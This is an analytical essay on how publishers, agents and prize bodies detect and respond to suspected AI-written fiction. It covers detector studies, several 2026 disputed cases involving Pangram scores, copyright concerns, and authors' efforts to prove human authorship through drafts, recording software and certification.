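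The test was informal, and Vara deliberately chose passages she expected to be tricky, including a couple that she thought could pass for AI. It doesn't follow that her friends would mistake a whole novel by the model for hers. But Mahajan says in the interview that if a book by Vara had a slightly weaker style and a better plot, he might simply suppose that she had toned her style down, as many authors do late in their careers. An editor who notices that an author's new manuscript sounds different could suppose the same.

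### Looking at the story instead of the sentences

Sentence style is the easiest part of a text to disguise, so Russell later studied plot, character and structure. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 published short stories by human authors. It used one model to infer a writing prompt from each story, and five others (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) to write new stories from the same prompts. Including the originals, this produced 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

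The researchers used a language model to compare a sample of the stories and propose questions that might separate human from AI storytelling, such as how often the story jumps in time. They ended up with 304 questions. Another model answered all of them for every story, and a classifier learned which answers pointed to AI. The main version ignored the 47 questions that had to do with style. Some of the differences were large:

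| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| Narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

The classifier scored 93.2% on stories it had not seen, using narrative features alone. The score is a macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and gives human and AI stories equal weight. Adding the style questions raised it to 96%. A classifier trained directly on the wording of the same stories reached 99.9%, so wording is still the better evidence when nobody has tampered with it.

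The researchers also had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten description and other typical faults, and the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. That is a much smaller drop than ordinary detectors showed on humanized abstracts, but this test was milder. The edits left the plot alone and covered only one model's stories. The researchers did not test fine-tuned models or AI drafts that human authors had restructured.

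StoryScope would also be less reliable on a book whose author and a model had divided the work, because it judges the plot. If chandlerks is right about *Shy Girl*, the plot is Ballard's and the sentences are mostly a model's, so StoryScope might well classify the novel as human. If a novelist wrote a model's plot in her own words, StoryScope might classify the book as AI-written.

An editor who used the table as a checklist would not learn much from any one sign. If she thought there was a 50% chance that a story was AI-written, noticing that the narrator explained the theme would raise it to 60%. The strongest AI sign in the table, emotion conveyed through the body, would raise it from 50% to 68%. The classifier does better because it weighs hundreds of answers together and has learned how common each is in tens of thousands of stories. Its score dropped to 84.8% when it used only the 30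 most dependable features.

### When reviewers accuse a book

Researchers tell participants in experiments that some of the texts are AI-written. Dibia instead looked at how often buyers raise the idea unprompted, in Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers from eight non-fiction categories. All the reviews were posted by 7 March 2026, before Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*. Dibia used language models to score whether each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and the scores matched a manual check in 49 of 50 reviews.

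Reviewers voiced suspicion of AI in 38 (4.4%) of 863 reviews with one to three stars. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening and 0.8% for American history. These are shares of critical reviews, mostly the ones Amazon ranked as most helpful, so the share of all readers who suspected AI could be much lower.

Dibia measured what reviewers claimed but did not establish how the books were written. At least two of the accusations were false, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019. One reviewer complained that the 2019 book read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT, which was released three years later. Publication dates can't reveal false accusations against newer books, so there may be more among those.

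Many reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship, and seven of the other 36 gave no evidence. The most common main reasons were prose style, in eight reviews, and shallow content, in seven. All six accusations in the computer security category were against guides to certification exams, which follow the published exam syllabus and are bound to be formulaic.

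Accusations deserve more weight when a publisher can check them without judging anyone's style. Reviewers of one herbal guide, for example, said that its author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Several reviewers making the same complaint may also be stronger evidence than one if they reached it independently, but that is often not the case once a controversy starts. The Goodreads reviewer who disliked the similes in *Shy Girl* later added a recommendation to watch the frankie's shelf video, and anyone who watched it before reading the novel would have known what to look for.

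### Why editors may do worse than the tests suggest

The readers in the article study knew they were looking for AI, had no other task, and got through eight to twelve articles an hour. At that pace, a 90,000-word novel would take one reader between 10 and 15 hours, and a panel of five at least 50 hours in total. An editor spends that long on a book she is editing, but her attention is on whether the story works, and an agent with a pile of submissions doesn't have that much time for each one. Shaw's figures suggest the pressure on publishers: four million books came out in the United States in 2025, 32% more than the year before, and most were self-published.

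Editors have even less chance to notice a problem in self-published books that arrive nearly finished. People at each stage can also assume that someone earlier has vetted the text. In 2026, readers suspected AI use in a prize-winning story published by the literary magazine *Granta*. Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* reports that *Granta* said it only copy-edits stories chosen by the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize. A copy-editor working on a story someone else has chosen has reason to correct the punctuation and leave a strange simile alone.

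The public is also more likely to spot AI fiction because it includes more readers. If one reader in 50 can recognise it, a team of six has about an 11% chance of including such a person, while 5,000 buyers would include about 100, any one of whom could start a discussion. But a large readership also produces more false alarms. If one reader in 100 wrongly suspects a human-written novel, 5,000 readers will include 50 accusers. A publisher that searched for its titles online would find accusations against some innocent authors, and the number would depend partly on the books' sales.

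Editors of commercial fiction have also seen a lot of formulaic prose written by people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes how self-publishing platforms track what readers finish and sometimes pay by the page read, which pushes authors towards familiar forms and repetition. Traditional publishers were producing formulaic fiction long before ChatGPT. Around 2010, chandlerks worked as a ghostwriter of novels for teenagers, and a committee would work out each plot on a whiteboard in about an hour, one cliché after another. An editor used to such books could easily assume that flat, repetitive prose came from a person writing in a hurry.

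## What have publishers and agents done when a manuscript was flagged?

Publishers and agents have rules about AI use but no agreed procedure for a book that a detector flags. Decisions about four other works varied widely in the eight months after Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*. A literary prize stood by a winning story that scored 100% on a detector, agents withdrew two novels that publishers were competing to buy, and a Canadian publisher dropped an author whose debut had just won a major French prize. All four allegations remain contested or unproven.

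### What the rules ask of authors

Hachette asks authors to disclose AI use, and Penguin Random House has trained its editors to agree with each author on limits to that use. Penguin Random House UK's *Response to consultation copyright and AI* commits the company to championing human creativity and defending intellectual property. The company has used some form of AI for at least a decade, for tasks such as forecasting sales, so it objects to replacing authors rather than to the technology itself.

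Agents can be stricter. Andrew Nurnberg Associates' client agreement forbids the use of AI in creating a work, except for background research. Niumata, a literary agent, writes in *The $2.5 Million Question* that fiction is ineligible for representation if a model has drafted it, partly generated it or "punched it up", but accepts grammar tools and talking through a plot problem with a chatbot. A commentator quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) would accept spellchecking, outlining and research if the author disclosed them, but thinks that asking a model for ideas gives it authority over the creative process. A novelist who asked a chatbot how to fix a plot hole and then wrote the scene herself would probably pass a detector and would satisfy Niumata, but she might well breach the Nurnberg agreement.

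Disclosure rules also give authors a reason to keep quiet about using AI, as McIlroy warned. Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI*, says that She Writes Press asks about AI use when authors submit work, and that people ignore the question or lie. Warner concedes that an author who tells the truth can expect a rejection. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, reports on its news page in *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) that Coral Hart, the pen name of a romance novelist who says she has produced 370 novels with AI since 2025, openly advises other authors not to disclose their AI use.

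Publishers have started checking manuscripts themselves. Just after the *Shy Girl* withdrawal, Friedman believed that none of the five biggest American publishers widely used detectors, though some houses used them to start a conversation with an author. An editor may find it easier to cite a third party's result than to make what sounds like a personal accusation. By November, Penguin Random House had said openly that it uses detection software.

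### The copyright motive

A publisher that buys a novel is paying for the exclusive right to sell copies, which in American law depends on the book having a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that AI-generated material qualifies for copyright only if a person contributed "sufficient expressive elements", and that writing prompts is not enough, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place an appeal court's ruling that copyright requires a human author, SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports.

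Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) describes the worst outcome, in which a publisher pays millions for a book that anyone may copy. That could happen with an entirely AI-generated novel. The publisher risks less with a mixed book, because the parts a person wrote are still protected. If a model wrote three chapters of a 30-chapter thriller, a rival might be free to copy those three but could not sell the whole book. Friedman told KERA that there is a lot of grey area between these extremes, and that nobody will know where the line falls until courts rule.

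A detector is only a rough guide to this legal risk. It may flag a chapter polished with AI even though most of the protected expression is still the novelist's, and it may miss an AI-generated chapter that was reworked to sound human and contains very little of the novelist's own expression. To assess the copyright risk, a publisher's lawyers need to know how the author worked, as its editors do.

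### Jamir Nazir: the prize stood

Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" was one of five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which the Commonwealth Foundation presents with the magazine *Granta*. In May, after *Granta* had published the story, readers pointed out that Pangram scored it as 100% AI-generated. According to the Authors Guild, both organisations stood by the story and noted that detectors are imperfect. The foundation also said it was reviewing its selection process.

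Sigrid Rausing of *Granta* sounded less sure. Global Voices quotes her as saying that the judges may have given a prize to "an instance of AI plagiarism", and that it was too early to know. The organisers therefore seem to have kept the award in place because they could not establish what had happened, not because they had cleared the author. A review of how judges choose winners would not establish what happened either.

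The score is some evidence of AI use, since Pangram rarely flags human fiction in independent tests, but the program could have misclassified all of such a short text because of Nazir's style. The organisers could have checked for this by scanning work that Nazir wrote before ChatGPT was released. A high score on an old story would have suggested a fault in the detector, while a low score would have made the new result harder to dismiss as an error.

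### Jerry Falade: the agents lost confidence

In the summer of 2026, 14 publishers competed for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports that the agents had presented it as "stunningly good". Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer that Warner puts at $2.4 million, though Plagiarism Today found reports ranging from $2 million to $4 million.

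Niumata says the first doubts came from an editor who, about three weeks into the submission, noticed odd, over-symmetrical comparisons while reading the book, and a flatness where a debut would usually be rough but alive. Falade's agents at Europa Content questioned him in detail and believed him when he denied using AI. But more questions followed, and after a meeting on 29 July they withdrew the book, telling publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". KERA reports that Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed the book, said Falade had given conflicting answers.

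Falade says he is completely innocent. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he used AI for research but not to write the book. SmarterArticles reports that he ran an open-source model on his own computer and asked it about, among other things, the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages that show how the book developed. He has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish the book.

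He also says that nobody asked him about AI, but the agents say they discussed it with him at least twice. A written record of their questions and his answers would settle this and show how serious the conflict in his answers was. An author who first says he used no AI and later mentions some research queries may seem to be changing his story, even if he thought the first question was about the writing. Nobody has said this happened here, but without the answers an outsider can't tell a misunderstanding from a lie.

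Detectors apparently played no part in the agents' decision. Falade feared that it was based on faulty software, and Gerald denied this. According to SmarterArticles, Europa ran no detector because it found Falade's explanation credible at the time, but some trade publications put the manuscript through Pangram. Falade says a journalist also submitted it to detection software without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 18 phrases of the form "not X, but Y" and 46 em dashes. If the scan covered a 90,000-word novel, that is about one such phrase every 5,000 words and one em dash every 2,000, which would be unremarkable in many novels written by people. The counts would mean more if the scan covered only a few chapters.

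The editor's suspicion is also hard to weigh. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 experiment in which Suvanto and colleagues showed 119 people excerpts from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers, each paired with a GPT-4.1 rewrite. Participants identified the original 49.9% of the time. But the excerpts were about 100 words long and participants had 90 seconds for each pair, while an editor who has read a whole manuscript has far more evidence.

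Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents, not the publisher, ended the deal. At the usual 15%, Europa's commission on $2.4 million would have been $360,000, so it had good reason to give its client the benefit of the doubt. But an agent also needs editors to trust the next manuscript, and all 14 bidders would have remembered this one. The decision is good evidence that the agents had lost confidence in Falade, but much weaker evidence that he used a model to write the book, which they did not claim.

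### Thélyson Orélien: evidence from early drafts

*Authors losing lifetime of creative works over AI* (Kateregga, 2026) reports that Thélyson Orélien left Haiti for Canada after the earthquake, and that Orélien's debut novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* (*It Was That or Die*), tells a similar story about a Haitian immigrant. The novel won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a major French award. Accusers then alleged that AI had written much of it, and *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (Nwafor, 2026) reported Orélien's denial in late September.

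The novel was also on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, but left contention amid the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. The plagiarism claims need different evidence, because anyone can check them by comparing the two texts. Proof of one charge would not establish the other, since writers can plagiarize without using AI.

Some weeks after the longlist appeared, Les Éditions du Boréal, the Canadian publisher that had discovered the book, dropped Orélien. Friedman reports that Boréal had found evidence of AI use in early versions of the manuscript. Entangled Text reports that Rowohlt then cancelled the German edition it had planned for spring 2027, saying that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship.

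Boréal's finding could be much stronger evidence than a detector score for the finished novel if the drafts contained a leftover prompt or a chatbot's reply, but not if the publisher had only run a detector on them. Boréal and Rowohlt also seem to have objected to something slightly different from what Orélien denied. He says he did not use AI to write the novel, but an author could say that truthfully and still have used a model in some way that the publisher expected to be told about.

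### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens: a decision in one day

*Wild Horse Country*, a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada, was the first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, a Canadian-born writer living in England. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, had taken more precautions than most. O'Keefe asked her about AI before signing her, and O'Connor Mertens categorically denied using it. The agency agreement contained the ban described above. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston's detectors, and both classified them as human-written.

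In November 2026 a British publisher, reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK, according to Friedman, ran the manuscript through Pangram. O'Keefe heard about the concerns at nine in the morning and had dropped her client, O'Connor Mertens, by the time she wrote to colleagues that day. Kathleen Schmidt, who writes a publishing newsletter, has reposted journalist Jeff Sneider's report, which reprints the letter in full. O'Keefe called Pangram's result "very concerning" but gave no percentage. She acknowledged that O'Connor Mertens had shown her 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, and said she was acting "out of an abundance of caution".

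The letter suspended every deal under negotiation and promised to undo those already agreed. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein and offers from Holland and Italy. One of Sneider's sources said the American rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money.

O'Connor Mertens denies that a language model wrote any of her prose. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly's tools for punctuation, grammar and formatting. In a statement reported in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that the work was her own. She is taking legal advice. The Nurnberg clause, read literally, might forbid even Grammarly, but O'Keefe did not give that as her reason. Pangram's published tests suggest that it rarely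 labels a text fully AI-generated because of such light corrections, though Grammarly can also rewrite whole sentences.

Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged a book that two other detectors had passed. Pangram may have been wrong, or the other two may have missed what it caught. How much the two passes should count depends on how accurate all three detectors are. Suppose that each of the other two catches 60% of AI-written books and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and that 1% of the books on an agent's list are AI-written. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.5% of human books, a book it flags has a 67% chance of being AI-written. A pass from one of the others lowers the chance to 45%, and a pass from both lowers it to 25%, if the detectors' errors are independent. But if Pangram wrongly flags only one human book in 3,200, the chance starts at 97% and is still 84% after both passes.

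O'Keefe had checked only portions of the novel, so AI text could have been elsewhere in it, and the two passes should count for less than they do in this calculation. She could have found out in an afternoon by asking which passages Pangram had flagged and running those through the other detectors. Some agents were angry that she had not defended her client, Friedman reports, and many writers were outraged that a score had outweighed 11 drafts. It is hard to say whether drafts can prove anything about AI use.

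### Why the decisions differed

Simon & Schuster stood by H.M. Wolfe after *The Atlantic* asserted on 27 July that Wolfe had written *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance that was originally self-published, with AI. Self-Publishing Advice traces the claim to Tuhin Chakrabarty's scan of self-published novels, which suggested that 60% of *Daggermouth* might be AI-generated. KERA reports that Simon & Schuster denied the accusations. The publisher released the hardcover on 28 July as planned. Falade, by contrast, lost his deal on 29 July.

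| Work | What raised suspicion | Other evidence | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazir's story | Readers' Pangram scan | None cited by the organisers | Prize organisers | Award stood |
| *Daggermouth* | Press report and research scan | None cited by the publisher | Publisher | Published as planned |
| Falade's novel | An editor's reading | Agents say his answers conflicted; he says he has dated drafts | Agents | Withdrawn |
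| Orélien's novel | Allegations after a prize | Boréal cites signs of AI in early drafts | Publishers | Author dropped, German edition cancelled |
| *Wild Horse Country* | A publisher's Pangram scan | Eleven drafts, and two detectors that passed portions | Agent | Withdrawn |

The strength of the detector's result does not explain the pattern. Nazir kept the prize with a score of 100%, while Falade lost a fortune though his agents never ran a detector. Timing explains more of it. Warner points out that a publisher can hardly stop a book once the print run is in the warehouse and customers' orders have shipped. Abandoning an unpublished manuscript costs much less. But a publisher can withdraw a published book if it wants to badly enough. Hachette's British arm discontinued *Shy Girl* months after releasing it, and Boréal dropped Orélien after his novel had begun winning prizes.

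Falade, who is Black, believes race played a part. SmarterArticles quotes him describing "a troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work could not be his own. Warner notes that Ballard, Wolfe and Falade are all writers of colour, and argues that outcomes are bound to be biased when publishers have no rules and act on impulse. Warner acknowledges that Wolfe's case doesn't fit this pattern, because her publisher supported her.

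A handful of scandals cannot show whether editors suspect some authors more readily than others. That would require knowing which manuscripts editors doubted but never reported, and who wrote them. Even a detector that treats all authors alike will produce unequal results if editors are quicker to scan some authors' manuscripts than others'. A publisher could reduce that risk by scanning every manuscript at the same stage, but it would then check many books that are unlikely to be AI-written, and a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

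Warner also suspects snobbery towards genre fiction and notes that its large online readership picks books apart in public. That fits *Shy Girl* and *Daggermouth*, but it fits Nazir's story and Orélien's novel less well, since both won literary prizes.

### The dispute over fair procedure

The Authors Guild argues that a publisher commits a "material contract breach" if it cancels a book solely because of an accusation or a detector result. A material breach is a failure serious enough to let the other side end the contract and seek damages. The Guild offers legal help to members who face false accusations. But its argument concerns contracts between authors and publishers, so it would have done little to help Falade or O'Connor Mertens, whose agents withdrew their books. An agent who has lost faith in a client can usually end the relationship without proving anything, and few publishers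 will then accept the manuscript.

No court has yet tested the Guild's view in one of these cases. Ballard, Falade and O'Connor Mertens have all mentioned lawyers or legal action, but Friedman, writing in late November, saw no lawsuits coming forward. She points out that such cases are slow and expensive, and that an author who sued would have to go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Those could include the author's chatbot accounts and every email the publisher has about why it ran the scan.

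Friedman is more favourable to detectors than the Guild is. She argues that people who call them inaccurate are usually relying on old information, using something other than Pangram's paid version, or testing no more than a couple of thousand words. She says the pattern of flags across a book-length manuscript can at least show that an author has relied too heavily on AI. That is a reasonable inference from Pangram's results on passages, but its error rate on complete novels is unknown.

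She suggests that the editor then tell the author, "I can tell AI has been involved in some way," and ask how. That may work well with an author who used a model and is willing to say so, but it is a poor way to begin with one who did not, because the author then has to argue against a conclusion the editor has already reached. Asking how the author wrote a particular chapter, before mentioning the score, would leave room to answer that AI was or wasn't involved.

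Niumata would use a Pangram score only as a reason to ask better questions, and wants the author to have a chance to produce drafts and dated files. She cites Schmidt, who ran her own newsletter through Pangram and got a result of 80% AI, although she says she wrote every word. This was a single false positive in which the program flagged 80% of the text, not an 80% false positive rate, as Niumata calls it. Warner has run personal writing through Pangram about seven times without a false alarm. Neither experience is enough to estimate the true false positive rate.

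Brinsa, in *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI*, wants publishers to explain what a technical finding establishes before it becomes a public verdict on an author's credibility. O'Keefe's letter to colleagues shows why this matters, because it included O'Connor Mertens's denial but not how much of the book Pangram had flagged or whether the author had seen the flagged passages. Editors across Europe learned that a detector's result contradicted a named writer's denial, but they had no way to judge how serious the contradiction was.

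Farber, who wants agents to act together, blames the growing sophistication of AI and what the article calls "industry witch hunts". A common approach would have helped in this case. If O'Keefe had scanned the whole manuscript with the program publishers were using, she would have seen the result before offering the book to anyone. She and her client could have discussed it in private, with time to compare the flagged passages against the drafts. Even if agents agreed on the software, they would still have to decide what result should stop a submission. Niumata refuses to accept any AI prose, which is much stricter than a publisher might need for copyright purposes.

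In *IMHO writing publishing awards have difficult decisions to make regarding AI*, Friedman asks whether an organisation should reject a work that Pangram rates as 23% AI-assisted, and how it would choose the cutoff. She expects bans on AI to fall away in the long run, because an institution without a ban can reject bad writing without policing percentages. That would spare prize judges a job they are badly placed to do, but publishers would still have a copyright problem, and readers who object to AI novels would still want to know what they were buying. In *The endgame of publishing’s AI-generated book problem*, Bernoff forecasts that publishers will instead combine a detector, a signed assurance from the author and their own instincts.

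### Relying on one company

Pangram was used in almost all of these disputes. It scored *Shy Girl* and Nazir's story, the British publisher used it on *Wild Horse Country*, and trade publications ran it on Falade's manuscript after his agents had chosen not to. Max Spero, a former Google employee, founded the company in 2023 with Bradley Emi, now its chief technology officer, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack announced a partnership with Pangram.

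Each scandal that begins with a Pangram score benefits the company by giving other publishers a reason to buy its software. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth describes a study that used Pangram's detector on 250,000 newspaper articles and reported AI text in 9% of American news. Four of the study's authors were Pangram employees. After the study, Spero urged publishers on LinkedIn to "strictly moderate AI-generated content". Sneider called O'Keefe's letter "a hell of an advertisement" for the program. The company's interest in these scandals doesn't make its results wrong, and researchers with no stake in it have found its detector the most accurate or close to it.

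If every publisher uses the same program, an author whose style it misreads has no other publisher to try. When an editor dislikes a novel, another editor may still love it. If 14 publishers ran the same version of Pangram on the same file, they would all get the same result, and it would be no more reliable than if one had run it. They might still take each other's withdrawals as confirmation. A shared program also makes AI use easier to hide, since an author only needs to rewrite until that program passes the text.

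A publisher could keep Pangram for the first scan, then use a strong general-purpose model to examine the flagged passages and explain its assessment, though the two might still share some errors. Buying a worse detector just for variety would not help. O'Keefe got reassuring results from two other programs for a book that Pangram then flagged.

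## Can an author prove that a book was written without AI?

An author cannot prove that a finished novel was written without AI, because she would have to account for every hour of work on it, including time away from her computer. She can only offer process evidence, meaning drafts, notes, timestamps or recordings that show how the book was written. This evidence can make her account more credible, but how much depends on how easily someone who had used AI could produce the same evidence. Some authors now offer it unprompted. Michel (2026), the novelist who writes Countercraft, said in a Substack note that an editor had started getting submissions whose authors offered to prove authorship with timestamped drafts.

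### Drafts and notes

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens presented 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but her agent dropped her anyway. Friedman doubts that such records could have cleared her. A writer who is stuck can load her notes and chapters into Claude and work through them over many conversations, asking it to fix a plot hole or the pacing. Friedman argues that people who don't pay for AI tools may instead imagine a writer typing one prompt and getting back a whole novel. Better notes make the model's help more useful, and a writer who worked this way would also have a large set of drafts, many of which she wrote herself.

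So drafts can't settle whether a book was written with AI, but they may still be some evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how often each kind of author could produce them. In the earlier example, a flagged book on an agent's list has a 67% chance of being AI-written. Suppose 90% of authors who wrote their own books can produce a long, consistent series of drafts. The table shows how the 67% changes with the share of AI users who can do the same.

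| AI users who can produce such drafts | Chance of AI if the author has drafts | Chance of AI if she has none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 93% |
| 60% | 57% | 89% |
| 90% | 67% | 67% |

The last row takes Friedman's argument to its limit, where drafts make no difference. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, but it has probably risen as more writers use AI for revision. Drafts also change the odds less when the detector is better. If the flag alone made AI use 97% likely, the drafts in the first row would lower the chance only to 91%. The right-hand column shows the risk of treating drafts as a test, because a novelist who keeps overwriting a single file would look guiltier for having no drafts.

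Friedman advises writers not to create a trail they wouldn't ordinarily have. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, instead recommends keeping an audit trail that takes twenty minutes to start. The case for keeping one is that a finished page "carries no memory" of how it got that way, as Avis (2026) puts it in *Show Your Receipts*. But a full record could be a lot of work. Trainer (2026), an intellectual property lawyer and novelist, asks in *Novels, AI and "Evidence"* whether authors must now save each day's edits, mark the changes between drafts and keep their editors' notes.

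Some drafts are better evidence than others. A chapter that the author emailed to a friend in 2021 has a date she can't easily change, and ChatGPT can't have written it. Drafts kept only on her own computer are weaker evidence, since she can reset the clock that dates her files and ask a model for a rougher version of a finished chapter. A developer of writing-record software, commenting on Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, said that every writer consulted would rely on drafts, but that revisions are just as easy to fake. That concern is fair, even though the developer has a product to sell.

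A publisher would learn most by tracing the flagged passages back through the drafts. If a paragraph developed over six versions, those versions are a good response to the flag. If it appears complete in one day's file and is absent from the previous day's, the publisher can ask the author about that paragraph specifically, although she may have written it in a notebook first.

Old files can also count against an author. Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions. Gaviola's *Proving Humanity* describes how a file can hold evidence its author has never noticed. In June 2026 an X user pointed out that text pasted directly from Claude into a fanfiction site left a label in the page's code, and readers targeted writers whose pages contained it. The label shows that the text was copied from Claude, but the writer might have written it herself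 and asked Claude only to check the spelling.

Evidence of the writing process has sometimes cleared people accused of using AI. Gaviola also describes a student at the University of California, Davis, whom a professor reported for cheating in 2023 after several detectors flagged his work. The university dropped the case after he presented his document history and testified at a hearing. Agents and publishers generally don't give novelists such a hearing.

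### Software that records the writing

Several companies now sell programs that record a book as the author writes it. *WIRED* reported on them in November 2026, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026). The makers of Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera say such tools can record typing and revision history and add timestamps and cryptographic hashes.

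A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the exact contents of a file. Changing even one comma produces a completely different code. An author can publish the hash of her manuscript without revealing the text. In *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files*, Gwern suggests putting it on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. If she later produces a file whose hash matches, that file must have existed when the hash was published. But someone could timestamp a novel written by ChatGPT in the same way, and ObraVera's developer concedes that the technology can show when a text was registered and who submitted it, but not whether AI generated it.

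A record of the typing seems closer to proof that a person composed the book. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, objects that a user can type in AI text word for word or have an automatic typing program fake the session. His company sells a rival way of checking books, but he is right. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 90,000-word novel takes under 38 hours, or about one working week, which is little work for a chance at a large advance.

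More elaborate software tries to distinguish composing from copying. Condrey (2026), in *Proof of Process*, a draft technical standard from the software firm WritersLogic, sets out how a program could do this:

1. At regular checkpoints, the program calculates a hash of the manuscript and links it to the one before, so that nobody can later add or remove a stage without breaking the chain.
2. It also runs a calculation that takes a known minimum time, however many computers someone uses, so a forger can't produce a long history in a few minutes.
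3. It records the rhythm of the typing and the type of each edit, such as adding, revising or moving text, but not the words themselves.

Someone composing tends to delete, go back and move things around, while someone copying mostly adds text steadily and corrects the occasional typo. The record could therefore expose a person who retyped a chatbot's novel. But a novelist who writes in longhand and types it up later would leave the same pattern, and a cheat who knew this could delete and rewrite a few sentences on every page to avoid it. The software also can't detect that a writer read a chatbot's version of a scene on her phone before writing her own. In the draft, Condrey explicitly rules out any claim to tell human from AI writing, and describes a naturally varied rhythm as "consistent with human input", not "proven human thought".

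Special hardware would not solve this either. *Towards Proof of Authorship*, by evancz, proposes keyboards that digitally sign each key press, which would make it harder for a typing program to pass as a person. But a person copying AI-generated text from a screen would still produce valid signatures.

Schools can avoid the problem by watching students work. evancz notes in *Old Books and Verified Text* that many Danish schools are returning to oral and handwritten exams, which work because the teacher is in the room. Nobody can supervise a novelist for two years, but an agent can question the author about why a chapter changed, as Jerry Falade's agents questioned him. This tests how well the author knows the book, though someone who devised the plot and had a model write the sentences might do very well.

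Many novelists move between several documents or dictate ideas into a phone, and no single program records all of that. Recording software also can't help with a book that is already finished. Friedman told *WIRED* that publishers and agents are unlikely to adopt any system that requires extra money or time, and that people could still forge or manipulate the records even if the industry agreed on a standard.

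### Human Authored certification

The Authors Guild launched a certification scheme called Human Authored for its members in January 2025. By March 2026 it had opened the scheme to other authors, and its British partner, the Society of Authors, had introduced its own version. Authors who register a book can put the scheme's logo on the cover. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by the time non-members could join.

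Nobody examines the book itself, although Literary Hub says that authors "submit their work for third party verification". According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an outside company checks the identity of authors who aren't members, and the Guild takes the author's word about the text because it knows of no truly reliable test. Non-members pay $10 a title. Each book gets a registration number in a public database. The Guild limits authors to ten titles a year without special permission, mainly to keep out people who mass-produce books.

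The author signs a licence agreement declaring that one or more people wrote the whole text, apart from a trivial amount. She can accept corrections from a spelling or grammar checker, but the book is ineligible if a tool rewrites full sentences or otherwise changes the text significantly. An author who wrote her own draft but had a chatbot polish it throughout could not truthfully sign.

The rules on plotting are less clear. The Authors Guild originally allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. Its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild removed both words from the definition after authors complained that a detailed AI outline could replace much of a writer's creativity. The FAQ now accepts outlining only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of the scheme. But the definition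 still covers only the text, so an author who wrote up a chatbot's plot entirely in her own words could apparently sign without breaking the agreement. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* says the British declaration expressly allowed brainstorming and research at its launch.

An author who makes a false declaration breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also be committing consumer fraud. The Guild says it will monitor use of the logo, follow up reports from the public, ask retailers to remove books and sue if necessary. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Friedman that a lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no money set aside for litigation. The Guild would also have to prove that the text was AI-generated, and it has no detector it trusts. A court could order the author to hand over her chatbot accounts, but the Guild would need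 good grounds for suspicion before paying for a lawsuit to see them.

Friedman thinks certification is meaningless without independent checks. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not quite honest about their AI use or think that their use doesn't count. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, she guessed that a quarter to a half of their books, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI text. Rasenberger answers that most authors are honest and that few would risk damages of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional logo.

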